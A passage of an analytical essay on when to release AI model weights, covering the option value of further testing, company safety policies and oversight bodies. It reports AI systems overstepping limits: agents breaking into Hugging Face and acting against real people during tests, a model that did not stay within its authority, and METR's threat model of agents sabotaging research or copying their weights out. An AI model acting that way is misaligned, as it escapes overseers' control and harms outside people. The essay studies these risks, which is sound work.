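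Suppose the developer in our example can wait for a second test, but the delay reduces the benefit by 10% because users go without the model in the meantime. If the second test shows whether the model is safe, the developer publishes only a safe model, and waiting is worth 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.86. If the developer waits, learns nothing and publishes anyway, it gets 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06. The option value is the difference, 0.80, which is the expected loss that the second test prevents.

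A more realistic second test might catch half of the dangerous cases and never flag a safe model. That would leave a 2% chance of publishing a dangerous model, so waiting would be worth 0.86 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.46.

| Loss if dangerous | Publish now | Wait and learn nothing | Wait, test catches half | Wait, test reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 20 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| L = 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

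The loss might be only 2 if the developer could withdraw the model, or if rivals already offered the same capability. Releasing immediately would then be worth 0.88, slightly more than waiting for a perfect test.

Let c be the share of the benefit that the delay costs, and s the share of dangerous cases that the second test would catch. Waiting saves psL on average and costs (1 − p)cB, so publishing at once is better than waiting when

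p < cB/(cB + sL)

With L at 20, this limit is about 0.5% for a perfect second test and 1% for one that catches half. A developer at 4% is below the limit for publishing at all but well above the limit for publishing without a second test. At 4%, even a weak second test is worth waiting for, provided it would catch more than 12% of the dangerous cases.

### The same idea in investment

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Their standard example is a factory whose future revenue is uncertain and whose cost the owner can't recover. Fisher shows that the basic versions of the two theories are formally equivalent.

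Suppose a factory costs 1,000 and would earn 100 this year. From next year it would earn either 150 or 50 a year forever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth 100 + 100/0.1 − 1,000 = 100, so a conventional calculation favours it. If the owner waits a year, she will build only if earnings rise to 150, and building would then be worth 150 + 1,500 − 1,000 = 650. Halving this for the probability and discounting it by a year makes waiting worth 295 today, which is more than the 100 from building now.

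Investors who ignore this can commit far too early. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found in simulations that, under reasonable assumptions, an investor should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) shows that, in general, an investor should commit only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The limit cB/(cB + sL) applies that condition to a release.

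Waiting has no option value if nobody will learn anything, as both Fisher and the OECD's *Quasi-option value* stress. A company that postpones a release by six months without planning further tests has mostly lost six months of benefits. It may still gain if other people use the time to prepare, which is the subject of a recent model of AI release.

### Whom a delay slows down

Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that people who can't get one model may get a similar one elsewhere. Sophisticated attackers might steal the model, copy it by training on its answers, or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, often have fewer alternatives. If attackers find substitutes sooner, withholding a model can delay defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at.

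In the model, each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. If that rate is λ and the capability is worth q to the group, publishing the weights now raises the group's expected capability at time t by

q × e^(−λt)

The exponential is the probability that the group would still have no substitute. In Commey's main example, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, publishing has added 0.43 units of capability for attackers and 0.47 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no way to get a substitute, gain nearly the full amount.

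Commey compares four policies by their total benefits minus harms, with future years discounted. Open weights also receive a one-time penalty because nobody can recall them. The welfare figures have no natural unit, so only the differences between policies matter.

| Policy | Welfare in the main example | Share of 2,048 parameter settings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted or restricted access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
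| Early access for selected defenders, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with removable safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards still deter casual misuse, so they are worth including even though experts can remove them. Early access helps defenders only if they install protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. In the main example, the best head start lasts 1.72 years and works about 72% of the time. If defenders needed two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start would work only 11% of the time.

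Each percentage in the table is the share of parameter settings in which a policy is best, not the probability that the policy is right. Commey chose the parameters for illustration, and the results change with the range of values considered. Restricted access is best in 7.7% of settings when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide.

Commey's model also leaves out learning about the AI system itself. Delay helps in the model because it gives defenders time to prepare, which reduces the loss but not the uncertainty. In our worked example, if defenders used the waiting period to cut L from 20 to 10, waiting would be worth 0.46 even without a second test, the same as waiting with a test that catches half of the dangerous cases.

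Commey notes that a private laboratory counts only the share of the harm it bears. If the developer in our example keeps the whole benefit but bears a tenth of the loss, its own L is 2, so it prefers to publish at once. Waiting for the second test is worth much more to society as a whole.

### When a company patches, pivots or stays silent

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) uses the theory of investment to explain why AI companies tend to alternate between quiet periods, small updates and occasional major changes. In the model, a company privately observes the state of its product, which drifts at random, while outsiders see only its noisy published results. The company can make a cheap, reversible patch or a "pivot", such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. It also controls how often it publishes results.

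Because each change has a fixed cost, the company patches the product only when the product's state reaches one limit and pivots only when it reaches another. Near these limits, the company stops publishing results for a short, announced period. Buhai predicts that companies will publish fewer results just before a major release and a burst of them when it happens, and that debt will affect the timing of pivots more than that of easily reversible patches.

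Buhai has not yet tested these predictions on data. His model is also of limited use for dangerous capabilities, because it measures welfare as the company's value plus the buyers' surplus, which leaves out harm to anyone else. He concludes that short, announced silences can raise this total. But during a silence, outsiders have only old test results, just before the company makes the change that is hardest to reverse. If that change might endanger people who are neither owners nor customers, outsiders need recent results.

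His advice to make changes easier to reverse is more widely useful. He suggests certifying that companies can undo a change quickly and isolate the affected parts. This would help with a hosted model but not with published weights, which cannot be recalled.

### One thorough test with a margin

There is always another test to run, so a developer that insists on waiting for the next one will never release anything. If a model scores far below the threshold after serious elicitation, its developer might reasonably put the probability of danger at 0.3%. Publishing is then worth 0.94 and waiting for a second test, even a perfect one, is worth 0.90, so more testing would lose more value than it adds.

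A second test may also miss the same things as the first. If it uses the same harness and similar tasks, it might catch only 10% of the dangerous models that the first test missed, and waiting for it would not be worthwhile even at 4%. OpenAI followed roughly this reasoning with gpt-oss when it tried hard to make the model dangerous and compared it with what was already available before deciding to publish it.

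However, the 0.3% figure assumes that the test was set up correctly. Suppose that, even after a clean result, there is a one in ten chance that the set-up was faulty, and that the probability of danger would then still be 30%. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.3%, which is high enough to justify waiting for a different kind of test. A safety margin of 20 points would not have covered the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses, so the second test should differ from the first as much as possible.

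### Catastrophic losses

If the loss is large enough, no existing test can show that the probability of danger is acceptably low. If L is 10,000 times B, the limit is 0.01%. A developer that starts with a 1% probability that its model is dangerous would need a test that misses fewer than one dangerous model in a hundred. It could show this only by trying the test on about 300 models known to be dangerous and catching them all. Nobody has 300 such models, and Barnett and Thiergart's argument about upper limits gives further reason to doubt that today's tests are that sensitive.

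CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* calls testing before deployment necessary but not sufficient, partly because later training or new tools can give a model new abilities. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release, in which case the decision that mattered was to build it. CFG wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to require safety guarantees before development begins.

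I find the argument convincing for the most capable models but not for all of them. Before testing, a small model that is weaker in every respect than dozens of public ones may have less than a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. The developer can publish it because of what people already know about similar models, and the test only has to confirm that nothing unusual has happened.

Withholding a model also isn't automatically right when L is very large. If keeping the model secret carries its own small chance of catastrophe, the developer has to compare that chance with the chance of catastrophe from releasing it.

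### Taking the reversible step first

A developer can often offer a model through its own interface before it publishes the weights. Suppose hosting the model during the waiting period recovers half of the cost of delay. If the model is dangerous, hosting causes a loss of 2, but 90% of the time it also reveals the danger before the weights go out. The average value is

0.96 × 0.95 − 0.04 × 2 − 0.004 × 20 = 0.75

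This is much better than the 0.46 from a private test that catches half of the dangerous cases. But if hosting also revealed only half of them, its value would be 0.43, because it would expose users to some harm without teaching the developer any more than the private test would. In this example, hosting is better than the private test only if it reveals at least 54% of the dangerous cases.

Hosting can be especially informative when people learn about a system mainly by using it. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not the land was developed. That assumption often fails for AI, since a developer can't fully predict what millions of users will try. A hosted release shows the developer some of what they try while it can still act on the information. It reveals less about what people would do with the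 weights, because hosted users can't freely retrain the model or remove its safeguards.

The hosted period must also be long enough for someone to find a problem. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 before publishing its largest version. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 only eleven days after it began hosting the model. The other three releases that Commey examines came with weights on the day of the announcement.

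The economic theory is less clear-cut when the decision is how much to release rather than whether to release. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise linearly. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) review cases in which the prospect of learning more could justify a larger commitment now, but they argue that the real exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice. Publishing weights is close to all-or-nothing, so the original result applies fairly directly.

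### The permanent costs of delay

Waiting can do irreversible harm too. If a hospital loses its records in a cyberattack, it won't get them back when a model that could have found the flaw is released six months later. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered, but delay allows irreversible warming.

In our example, waiting for a test that catches half of the dangerous cases is worth 0.30 more than publishing now. If the delay would also cause permanent harm, and the expected harm is above 0.30, the developer should publish now. With a perfect second test, that threshold rises to 0.70.

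*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that delaying release increases a different danger, because the developer can keep using the model internally, including to build the next one. This widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else has seen. By the time a model capable of seizing power is considered for public release, that model, or the few people who control it, may already be too powerful to stop. Earlier release would give outside researchers better models to study and make the public more aware of what AI can do.

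The essay's author thinks Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it. When the essay appeared, the company had been using the model internally for four months. The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and that its effect over one to five years is unclear. Public release also lets other companies use the model in their own AI research, which the author thinks is plausibly its biggest disadvantage. The author tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

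This is a stronger argument for hosting a model than for publishing its weights. Hosting would give the public and most researchers much of what the author wants for them, and the company could still withdraw the model. The argument for publishing weights is strongest for people whom hosting doesn't serve, such as defenders whose legitimate requests a hosted model refuses.

### Where the disagreements lie

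Much of the disagreement is about L, the size of the loss. If the probability of danger is 4% and waiting loses 10% of the benefit, a developer should publish at once when L is below 2.4. If L is above 24, it should not publish based on the first test. Between those values, it may publish, but waiting is better if a good enough second test is available. A capability score can't determine L, which depends on who will use the model, what they will do and how well others can defend themselves.

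Estimating L better may therefore help more than refining the theory of waiting. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value made some difference to how much forest was worth keeping, but considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world.

People also disagree about how much more a developer can learn before release. Some people expect new methods to keep revealing hidden abilities, because GPT-4 Turbo rose from 5% to 71% in a better harness. Others expect little from a sixth test when five similar ones have had the same result. Either view can be right, depending on the test.

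The decision also depends on what others will release. AISI estimates that open models match closed ones on hacking tasks after four to seven months, so withholding a leading model may delay wide access by only about that long. But a rival's model reduces the benefit of publishing as well as the loss. If the benefit B falls to 0.1 and the loss L to 2, the limit is still 4.8%. "Someone else will publish it anyway" is a good reason to publish only if the rival's model reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the benefit. That depends on who would go without if the model were withheld, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find substitutes.

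### Deleting a model

The same rule applies to a company that wants to delete a model because it did badly on a test. Let S be what the company saves by deleting the model and V what it loses if the model would have proved valuable. The company should delete the model only if the probability that it is valuable is below S/(S + V). If storage costs 1 and training a replacement costs 1,000, the limit is about 0.1%, and one low score in one harness is rarely enough evidence that the probability is below that.

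Waiting also costs much less here than before a release, because the company pays only for storage. McDonald and Siegel applied their analysis to scrapping a project as well as starting one. For a model, the option may even become more valuable with time, because better harnesses can bring out abilities that the first test missed.

The risk of theft makes it harder to justify keeping a model that looks dangerous. Suppose a worrying test result puts the probability of danger at 30%, and the chance of theft before a second test is 1%. With L at 20, keeping the model has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.06. If the second test will correctly show whether the model is dangerous, the company can publish it if it is safe, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The expected gain is larger than the expected loss, so the company should keep the model and retest it.

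With L at 10,000, the expected loss from theft rises to 30, and deleting the model is better than keeping it under the same security. The company could also move the files to an isolated facility. If this reduced the chance of theft to one in 100,000, the expected loss would fall to 0.03, and keeping the model for a second test would again be better, provided the facility cost less than about 0.60.

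## What company policies, laws and proposals require after the first test

A developer that postpones an irreversible release has to decide when to test again, how far below the threshold the model must score, and who should check the result. Company safety policies and a few laws and codes answer some of these questions, and researchers have proposed stricter procedures. Most of these rules assume that the developer still controls the model, so they work best when a mistake is easiest to correct.

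### When a company has to test again

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test its models every three months. A year later, one round of tests finished three days late, and Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains that the extra days had let its staff get better at drawing out the models' capabilities, and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. The company also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason before it answered.

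Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, now relies less on a fixed list of tests. It says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is low and commits Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports on its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that these reports appear every three to six months and that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time.

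OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework ties testing to events. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as smaller updates that turn out to be much more capable than expected. A significant change in how people can use an existing model can also make the earlier assessment inapplicable. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework relies on repeated "early warning" tests.

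The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow it must do a full risk assessment before releasing a model that poses systemic risk, and run lighter tests at set points during its development. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit can reveal that a company has stopped following its own procedures, but it may come eleven months after the company has published a model's weights.

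| Document | What leads to a new assessment | Margin | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Periodic Risk Reports, with updates between them for individual models | No fixed figure | The company, with outside review of some reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New frontier models, unexpected gains, major changes in use | No fixed figure | An internal advisory group; the company's leaders decide |
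| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular early-warning tests | An alert level below the critical one | Mainly internal bodies |
| EU code, July 2025 | Release, material changes, six-monthly updates | Required, but no fixed figure | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the EU's AI Office |

### How much margin a schedule needs

Google DeepMind sets its alert level low enough that a model should trigger it before reaching the critical level, even if the model reaches the critical level between rounds of tests. The gap between the two levels therefore depends on how often the company tests and how fast its models improve. For example, if the critical level is a score of 50% and the company's best model gains 3 percentage points a month, the alert level should be no higher than 41% with tests every three months, or 32% with tests every six months.

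If progress speeds up to 6 points a month, the six-month alert level falls to 14%. Such a speedup is plausible. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, which had seen internal data, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That finding doesn't convert directly into test points, but a company that kept its old margin through such a speedup would have less protection than it thought.

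Anthropic's early policy called for a 6x buffer, meaning that a model that passed should still be safely below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). In 2024 the company reported that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't predict one with confidence using its techniques. It used observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the danger minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

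A longer interval between tests isn't necessarily worse, since a careful test every six months may miss less than a hurried one every three. But the company needs a larger margin to cover the longer interval, and no one can check whether it has one unless it states the margin as a number.

### Acting when a capability can't be ruled out

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. That is a sensible way to handle an uncertain result, because the report is due even if Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the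 threshold.

The threshold has since changed. Under version 3.4, a company's models meet it if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research by AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

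The policy counts a doubling that the company observes or expects. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is going.

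The second conclusion is a forecast, which no test of Mythos 5.2 could have produced. Such a forecast lets a company strengthen its security before the dangerous model exists, but if the forecast is wrong, the company pays for protection it doesn't need. The company can easily relax security later, so the forecast doesn't have to be as certain as a judgement that a model's weights are safe to publish.

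OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty in August 2026, when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. A company that waited for a definite result before adding safeguards could therefore break its own rule while still testing. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and it limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers when the release began two days later.

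The classification changed the terms of the release but didn't prevent it. Astra's later success on AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, suggests that the caution was justified. That caution was possible only because OpenAI hosts the model. If the company had already published the weights in August, it could not have acted on the same doubt.

OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority, not because of its capability levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the decision delayed an improved Astra by six or seven weeks at most and left all of OpenAI's options open.

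### Publishing weights and hosting them

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can make an earlier assessment inapplicable, so approval to host a model doesn't automatically extend to publishing its weights. DeepSeek's policy goes further by requiring separate approval for publication and, for the riskiest models, documented evidence of a safety margin.

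Anthropic's policy reaches a similar result indirectly. For models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. That argument seems hard to make for weights that anyone can download. For more capable models, Anthropic suggests security that can keep out even well-resourced attackers. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow them alone because less careful companies might then determine the pace of AI development.

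The EU code requires companies to protect a model's weights until they either publish them or securely delete them. It exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public. Both rules make sense for security, since there is no reason to steal weights that anyone can download. But under these rules the decision to publish depends entirely on the earlier risk assessment, because a company can't recall published weights, whatever a later six-monthly update shows.

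### Retirement and deletion

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of later models that it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It can still retire a model, which ends customers' access. Anthropic said the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in line with their number, while storing the weights is much cheaper.

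The promise makes retirement reversible in principle, if the company has also kept software that works with the weights. Researchers can also use preserved models to check new tests against old results.

The promise doesn't clearly cover candidates that a company rejects before release, which are the models most at risk from a single bad test. If a company trains ten versions, releases one and uses none of the others, a policy limited to released and heavily used models allows it to delete the other nine. A promise to preserve weights for decades also commits the company to guarding any dangerous ones for that long.

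### Testing before internal use

A model can cause harm before any customer sees it. METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a company's own AI agents could try to sabotage its research, copy their weights to computers outside its control or win over human supporters. Some of this could happen during training, so a test just before public release would come too late to prevent it.

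The essay compares AI developers with people who work on dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology, who have to take strong security measures long before deployment. It also objects to secrecy, because if a company announces a model only at release, the public may have been exposed to the risk for months without knowing or agreeing.

Events in 2026 support the argument for testing earlier, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no release decision was pending. But a score from an unfinished model is poor evidence about the finished one, so a company needs one test before internal use and another before release, even if the model passes the first.

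Some company rules now apply before a model is released. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could carry out sabotage with irreversible effects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and includes a review process before internal use. It assesses irreversible threats from internal use separately from reversible ones.

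Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of development. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would run mandatory tests, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

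Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its methods for aligning models with human values. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Stopping before training slows a company down, but it avoids the harder question of what to do with dangerous weights once they exist.

### Declaring what an evaluation assumes

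Barnett and Thiergart, who doubt that evaluations can establish an upper limit on a model's ability, have proposed that regulators require developers to declare and justify each assumption behind their evaluations. The main assumptions are that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that its test tasks are good stand-ins for the real ones, and that its elicitation was adequate. A developer that uses tests to forecast what future models will do would also have to justify the assumptions behind the forecast.

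They want development to stop if the tests show unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions. They also believe that developers currently can't justify many of them, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly might halt a lot of work on advanced models. Whether people see this as a reason to adopt or reject the rule will depend on whether they consider that work too dangerous.

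The rule is easier to defend if it applies only to irreversible decisions. A company that couldn't justify its elicitation could still host a model under supervision, but it couldn't publish the weights. A public list of assumptions would help outsiders even if it couldn't stop a decision. If a company declares that attackers will spend no more than $10,000 on computing, a critic can check whether that is realistic. The critic would have much less to check if the company published only a score of 12%.

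Anthropic's August report already has something like this structure, except that Anthropic decides for itself whether its justification is good enough. The report builds its case on numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that abilities change suddenly with scale or that models are more aware of being evaluated than the company believes.

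### Checking the argument link by link

The argument can fail even if each assumption holds, because a developer usually combines studies of different things. As the earlier legal example showed, a good benchmark result and a good study of lawyers' reviews can together still fail to support the conclusion. Reynolds cites a case where this mattered, in which companies advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how they had built them. Researchers who tested the tools found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

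Reynolds proposes a "projectibility audit", where projecting means extending a result from observed cases to unobserved ones. An evaluator first splits the argument into links. For an open-weight release, one link might run from a fine-tuned model's scores to what outsiders could do with the weights, and another from those abilities to the harm that would follow.

The evaluator then describes both ends of each link by the object studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The description at the end of one link has to match the description at the start of the next, or the developer needs separate evidence to connect them. Suppose the first link ends with "success on simulated networks without defenders" and the second begins with "success on real company networks". Both could be labeled "hacking ability", but the descriptions don't match because the conditions differ.

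The descriptions must match, and the evaluator also has to check that the studies make compatible assumptions and don't share data or closely related models. Such overlap could make two pieces of support look independent when they aren't. The evaluator then marks each link as supported, defeated or unresolved. Reynolds opposes combining these statuses into a single score because that would hide which link is weak.

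A record in this form also reduces the work of retesting. If the company changes only the filter on its hosted service, it needs to recheck the links that concern the hosted service, but not those about the bare weights. If someone publishes a much better harness, the company needs to recheck the link from the old scores to outsiders' abilities, but not a study of how well hospitals protect their networks. However, if the company has overlooked a dependency, it will fail to recheck a link that it should.

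### Authorisations that expire

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, applies a similar idea to the decision itself. R-BED, short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, treats permission to operate an AI system as something that lapses unless someone renews it. His invented example is an agent that issues refunds. The procedure has several steps:

1. The company describes the whole system, including the model's prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards.
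2. It writes down specific claims, such as that a check on the server rejects any refund over the limit, whatever the model writes. If a claim is about a rate, the company sets the highest acceptable rate before testing.
3. It tests each claim and marks it supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A claim about a rate counts as supported only if the upper end of the confidence interval is within the limit.
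4. A named person decides whether to deploy the system, restrict it, pass the decision to someone more senior, fix it or stop it. Permission to operate always has an expiry date, which can't be later than the final expiry date of the evidence behind it.
5. The company watches for changes, and each change affects only the evidence that depends on the changed part.

The second and third steps prevent a company from treating a few failure-free runs as proof of safety. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, by the same calculation that applies to a model's failed attempts.

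For the fifth step, the company records in advance how strongly each piece of evidence depends on each part of the system. Srivastava suggests these default responses:

| How much the evidence depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

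"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. If the evidence needs a retest, the claim stands until a deadline but can't justify giving the system more power. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim becomes unresolved again. In the refund example, a major update to the model invalidates only one piece of evidence, but the permission to operate depended on it, so someone has to review that permission. Srivastava leaves this decision to a person instead of automating it.

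R-BED has stricter rules when a possible harm is severe or irreversible. The company can't fully deploy the system while a claim about such a harm is unresolved. Limiting the system to 5% of users isn't enough, because those users would face the same danger. The company has to name a tested safeguard, outside the model, that blocks the harm. The evidence can't come only from the people who built the system, and the person who approves it can't be the one who evaluated it.

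Srivastava also warns against assuming that safeguards fail independently. If one fails 10% of the time and another 20%, the chance of both failing would be 2% under independence, but it could be as high as 10% if the two tend to fail together.

The scheme has some gaps. Small patches can add up to a large change even if none of them requires a retest. For example, 20 patches that each raise the rate of wrongful refunds by 0.1 points would together raise it by 2 points, twice a limit of 1%. Srivastava acknowledges this and suggests that companies limit the total change. He also acknowledges that nobody has tested whether R-BED improves decisions, and that if the tests are poor, a system can be unsafe even when its record follows every rule.

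Published weights stay in use after an approval lapses. For an open-weight release, R-BED is therefore useful mainly at the beginning, because it stops the company from treating an unresolved claim as a safe one.

### Who can insist on a test

Most of these rules still rely on the company to report its own results. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but largely dependent on self-reporting. Anthropic has since allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. When METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research, it had access to staff and to unreleased models' scores. Anthropic removed a lot from the published version of the study, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

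The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) can't approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains, and it sees models before release only if companies agree. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes reports from later that month that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them.

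Washington then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A retesting schedule that depends on AISI could fail at any point if a company or a foreign government changes its mind.

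The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models for the US government. In June 2026, administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It kept testing models internally. Officials who see the results may make better decisions, but companies choosing an AI supplier and researchers checking a developer's claims can't use unpublished results.

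Testing itself can also be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had gone outside the limits of their task and acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most of the institute's evaluation work could resume, after it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them.

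AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Removing that access makes a test safer but can lower the score, which raises the risk of a false negative. Evaluators could reduce that risk by building a realistic copy of the internet services an attacker would use, at some expense.

Cost limits how much any of these bodies can do. Before 2025, when AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, it said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model, and it chose models partly by how much computing power had gone into training them. Long tests are particularly expensive to repeat. At the median cost and time of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, the 2,995 runs needed to bound a failure rate below 0.1% would cost about $500,000 and take more than five years if an evaluator did them one at a time. A large developer could afford these runs before publishing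 a model's weights and do them in parallel, but they would be a heavy burden for a small developer, and nobody could repeat them after every patch.
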